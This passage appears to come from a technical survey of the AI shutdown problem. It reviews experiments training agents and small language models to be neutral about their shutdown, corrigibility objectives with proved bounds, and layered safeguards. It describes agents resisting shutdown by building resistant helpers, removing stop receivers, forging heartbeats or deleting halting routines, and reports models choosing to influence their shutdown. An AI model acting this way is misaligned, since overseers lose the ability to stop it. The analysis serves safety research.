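In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the scheme on simple agents in a single grid world. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grid worlds, where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, these agents collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for the episode length they chose than ordinarily trained agents did, depending on the algorithm. The software gave the agents the time remaining until shutdown as an input, so they did not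 have to infer it.

The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a more demanding test of two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each of 500 prompts, the model could make an early shutdown less likely. Doing so always raised its expected score but lowered its score for each possible length, so an agent that followed Thornley's rule would never do it.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
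|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly had an effect, even though the models had practised only on choices whose outcomes were certain. But an average probability of 0.30 is high for an agent that makes many decisions. If Qwen sampled its answers from these probabilities, there would be about a 97% chance of it influencing its shutdown at least once in ten such prompts. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would almost never influence its shutdown.

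Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score for every length, as the rule requires. Llama became less likely to do so even then, so it may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown in general. In an earlier experiment, the prompts mentioned a human overseer whom a smaller Llama model could influence, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. All these prompts offered a list of labelled options, so they don't test whether a model working by itself would notice that an action affects when it will be stopped.

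A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST does not guarantee that an agent won't build helpers that resist shutdown. It adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was building. These properties would help with copies, but not with the helper built from a kit in the earlier example. Removing that helper's stop receiver lowers the helper's value by 0.5 if the button stays up and raises it from 0 to 9.5 if the button goes down, so a neutral agent openly removes the receiver.

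*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutrality has a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. Suppose a short run lets the agent collect a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4. A neutral agent takes each run half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. If the long run's coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average only 51, yet it would still get full marks for usefulness because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each run length. Thorstad compares this to a person who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in both cases they will be richer if they don't pay. This person overlooks the effect of paying on the chance of jail.

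Part of this loss is unavoidable for any agent that leaves its button alone. But a neutral agent also won't give anything up to extend its run in ways its overseers would welcome, such as charging its battery. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They plan to test Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too.

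### Objectives in a strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for disobedience.

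Before each action, the agent can wait for approval, act without it or switch itself off. It scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 otherwise. Suppose the weights are 100, 50, 40, 30 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Acting without approval then scores 200 less on deference than waiting does. It could gain at most 80 on truthfulness, 30 on irreversible effects and 20 on the task, a total of 130, so waiting scores at least 70 more overall.

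Deference depends on the agent's own choice to wait, so it doesn't require predicting a button press or editing that prediction, but people have to approve every action. The second objective relies on the world model because the agent must judge whether an action would stop the off switch from working. If the designers left a typed shutdown command out of this objective, only the approval step and the general penalty for irreversible effects would protect that command. After an ontology shift, the designers would have to find the off switch in the agent's new world model.

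Nayebi also proves a bound for an agent that has learned the objectives imperfectly. A failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or doing something irreversible. In a single step, its probability is at most

C(ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>).

Here ε<sub>model</sub> is the largest error in the learned total score, ε<sub>ctrl</sub> is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins like the 70 above. With margins of 70, 30 and 10, C is about 0.15. If the agent plans perfectly and its learned score is never wrong by more than 0.1, the probability of failure is at most about 6%. If the largest error is 2, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

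The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorems require a limit on the error in every possible history. Suppose the agent has learned deference perfectly except in one history in a million, where a stop request arrives in an unfamiliar form and it scores waiting as −1 instead of +1. If that score has a weight of 100, the agent's total score is off by 200 in that history. The mean-squared error is 0.04, but the limit in the theorems has to be at least 200. Nayebi regards the remaining problem as ordinary machine learning with good data coverage, but a useful bound requires accuracy even in the situations that are rarest in the data.

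For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability of the token that ends the model's output. This is a proxy, because a model also ends its output whenever it finishes a message, and the software that runs it may then prompt it to continue the task.

The theorem for many steps also requires an extremely short-sighted agent. If the agent discounts value by a factor γ per step, every safety margin must exceed 2B<sub>max</sub>γ/(1 − γ), where B<sub>max</sub> is the largest total score possible in one step. B<sub>max</sub> is more than four times the fourth weight, and the smallest margin can't exceed that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9.

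With such a discount, the agent with two periods of work would lose 1 and gain less than 0.56 by disabling its button, so even an ordinary planner would leave the button alone. The bound also grows more than ninefold with each added step. It therefore gives no useful assurance about agents that plan far enough ahead to have much reason to resist being stopped.

The many-step theorem assumes that any helper the agent builds inherits the same five objectives. Nayebi proves that if someone can tamper with an agent, no program can decide in every case whether the agent will ever violate the rules, but a program can efficiently check a limited number of steps.

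### Safeguards with a common cause of failure

Designers can combine several safeguards, as Holtman recommends for his agents. If three safeguards each fail in 10% of emergencies and their failures are independent, all three fail together in only 0.1%. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from one error in the agent's world model that defeats all three, they fail together in at least 5% of emergencies. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

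Several of the safeguards described so far use the agent's own predictions:

| Safeguard | What the agent's world model must get right |
|---|---|
| Planning under do(B = unpressed) | Which events stop the agent |
| Halting when expected reward is too high | How much reward a plan will earn |
| Halting when a break-in is predicted | Whether a plan will set off the alarms |
| Halting when the heartbeat on the stop wire is missing | Nothing, since the halting code reads the wire |
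| Halting after a maximum running time | Nothing, since the halting code reads a clock |

An ontology shift could defeat the first three together. If the program that translates the old variables maps the stop signal and the alarms to the wrong parts of the new model, the edit no longer removes the agent's reason to cut the stop wire, and the forecast no longer shows a break-in. If the new model also underestimates the plan's reward, the limit on expected reward doesn't halt the agent either.

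The clock and the heartbeat do not share this weakness, but they can still fail as a result of the edit failing. Once the edit fails, the agent gains by avoiding every kind of halt, so it has a reason to stop the clock and forge the heartbeat. Carey's requirement that the agent have no incentive to damage the module therefore applies to each safeguard, however simple its code.

Separate shutdown mechanisms can deter even a planner with no edit if it has to disable all of them. Suppose overseers use n mechanisms, any of which can halt the agent, and disabling each one lowers the agent's utility by 1. Disabling them all yields a utility of 20 − n and leaving them alone yields 15, so the agent leaves them alone if there are six or more. This protection disappears if all six call the same halting routine, because the agent can then delete that routine and lose only 1 unit. The protection also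 weakens as the job gets longer. With a hundred further periods at stake, avoiding a stop gains the agent 500, so six mechanisms no longer deter it.

Designers can look for weaknesses that safeguards share by deliberately damaging the world model in an isolated test system. They might delete the stop variable, swap two sensors or reverse a causal arrow, then check which safeguards still halt the agent. If one fault disables three safeguards, designers should count the three as a single safeguard against that fault.
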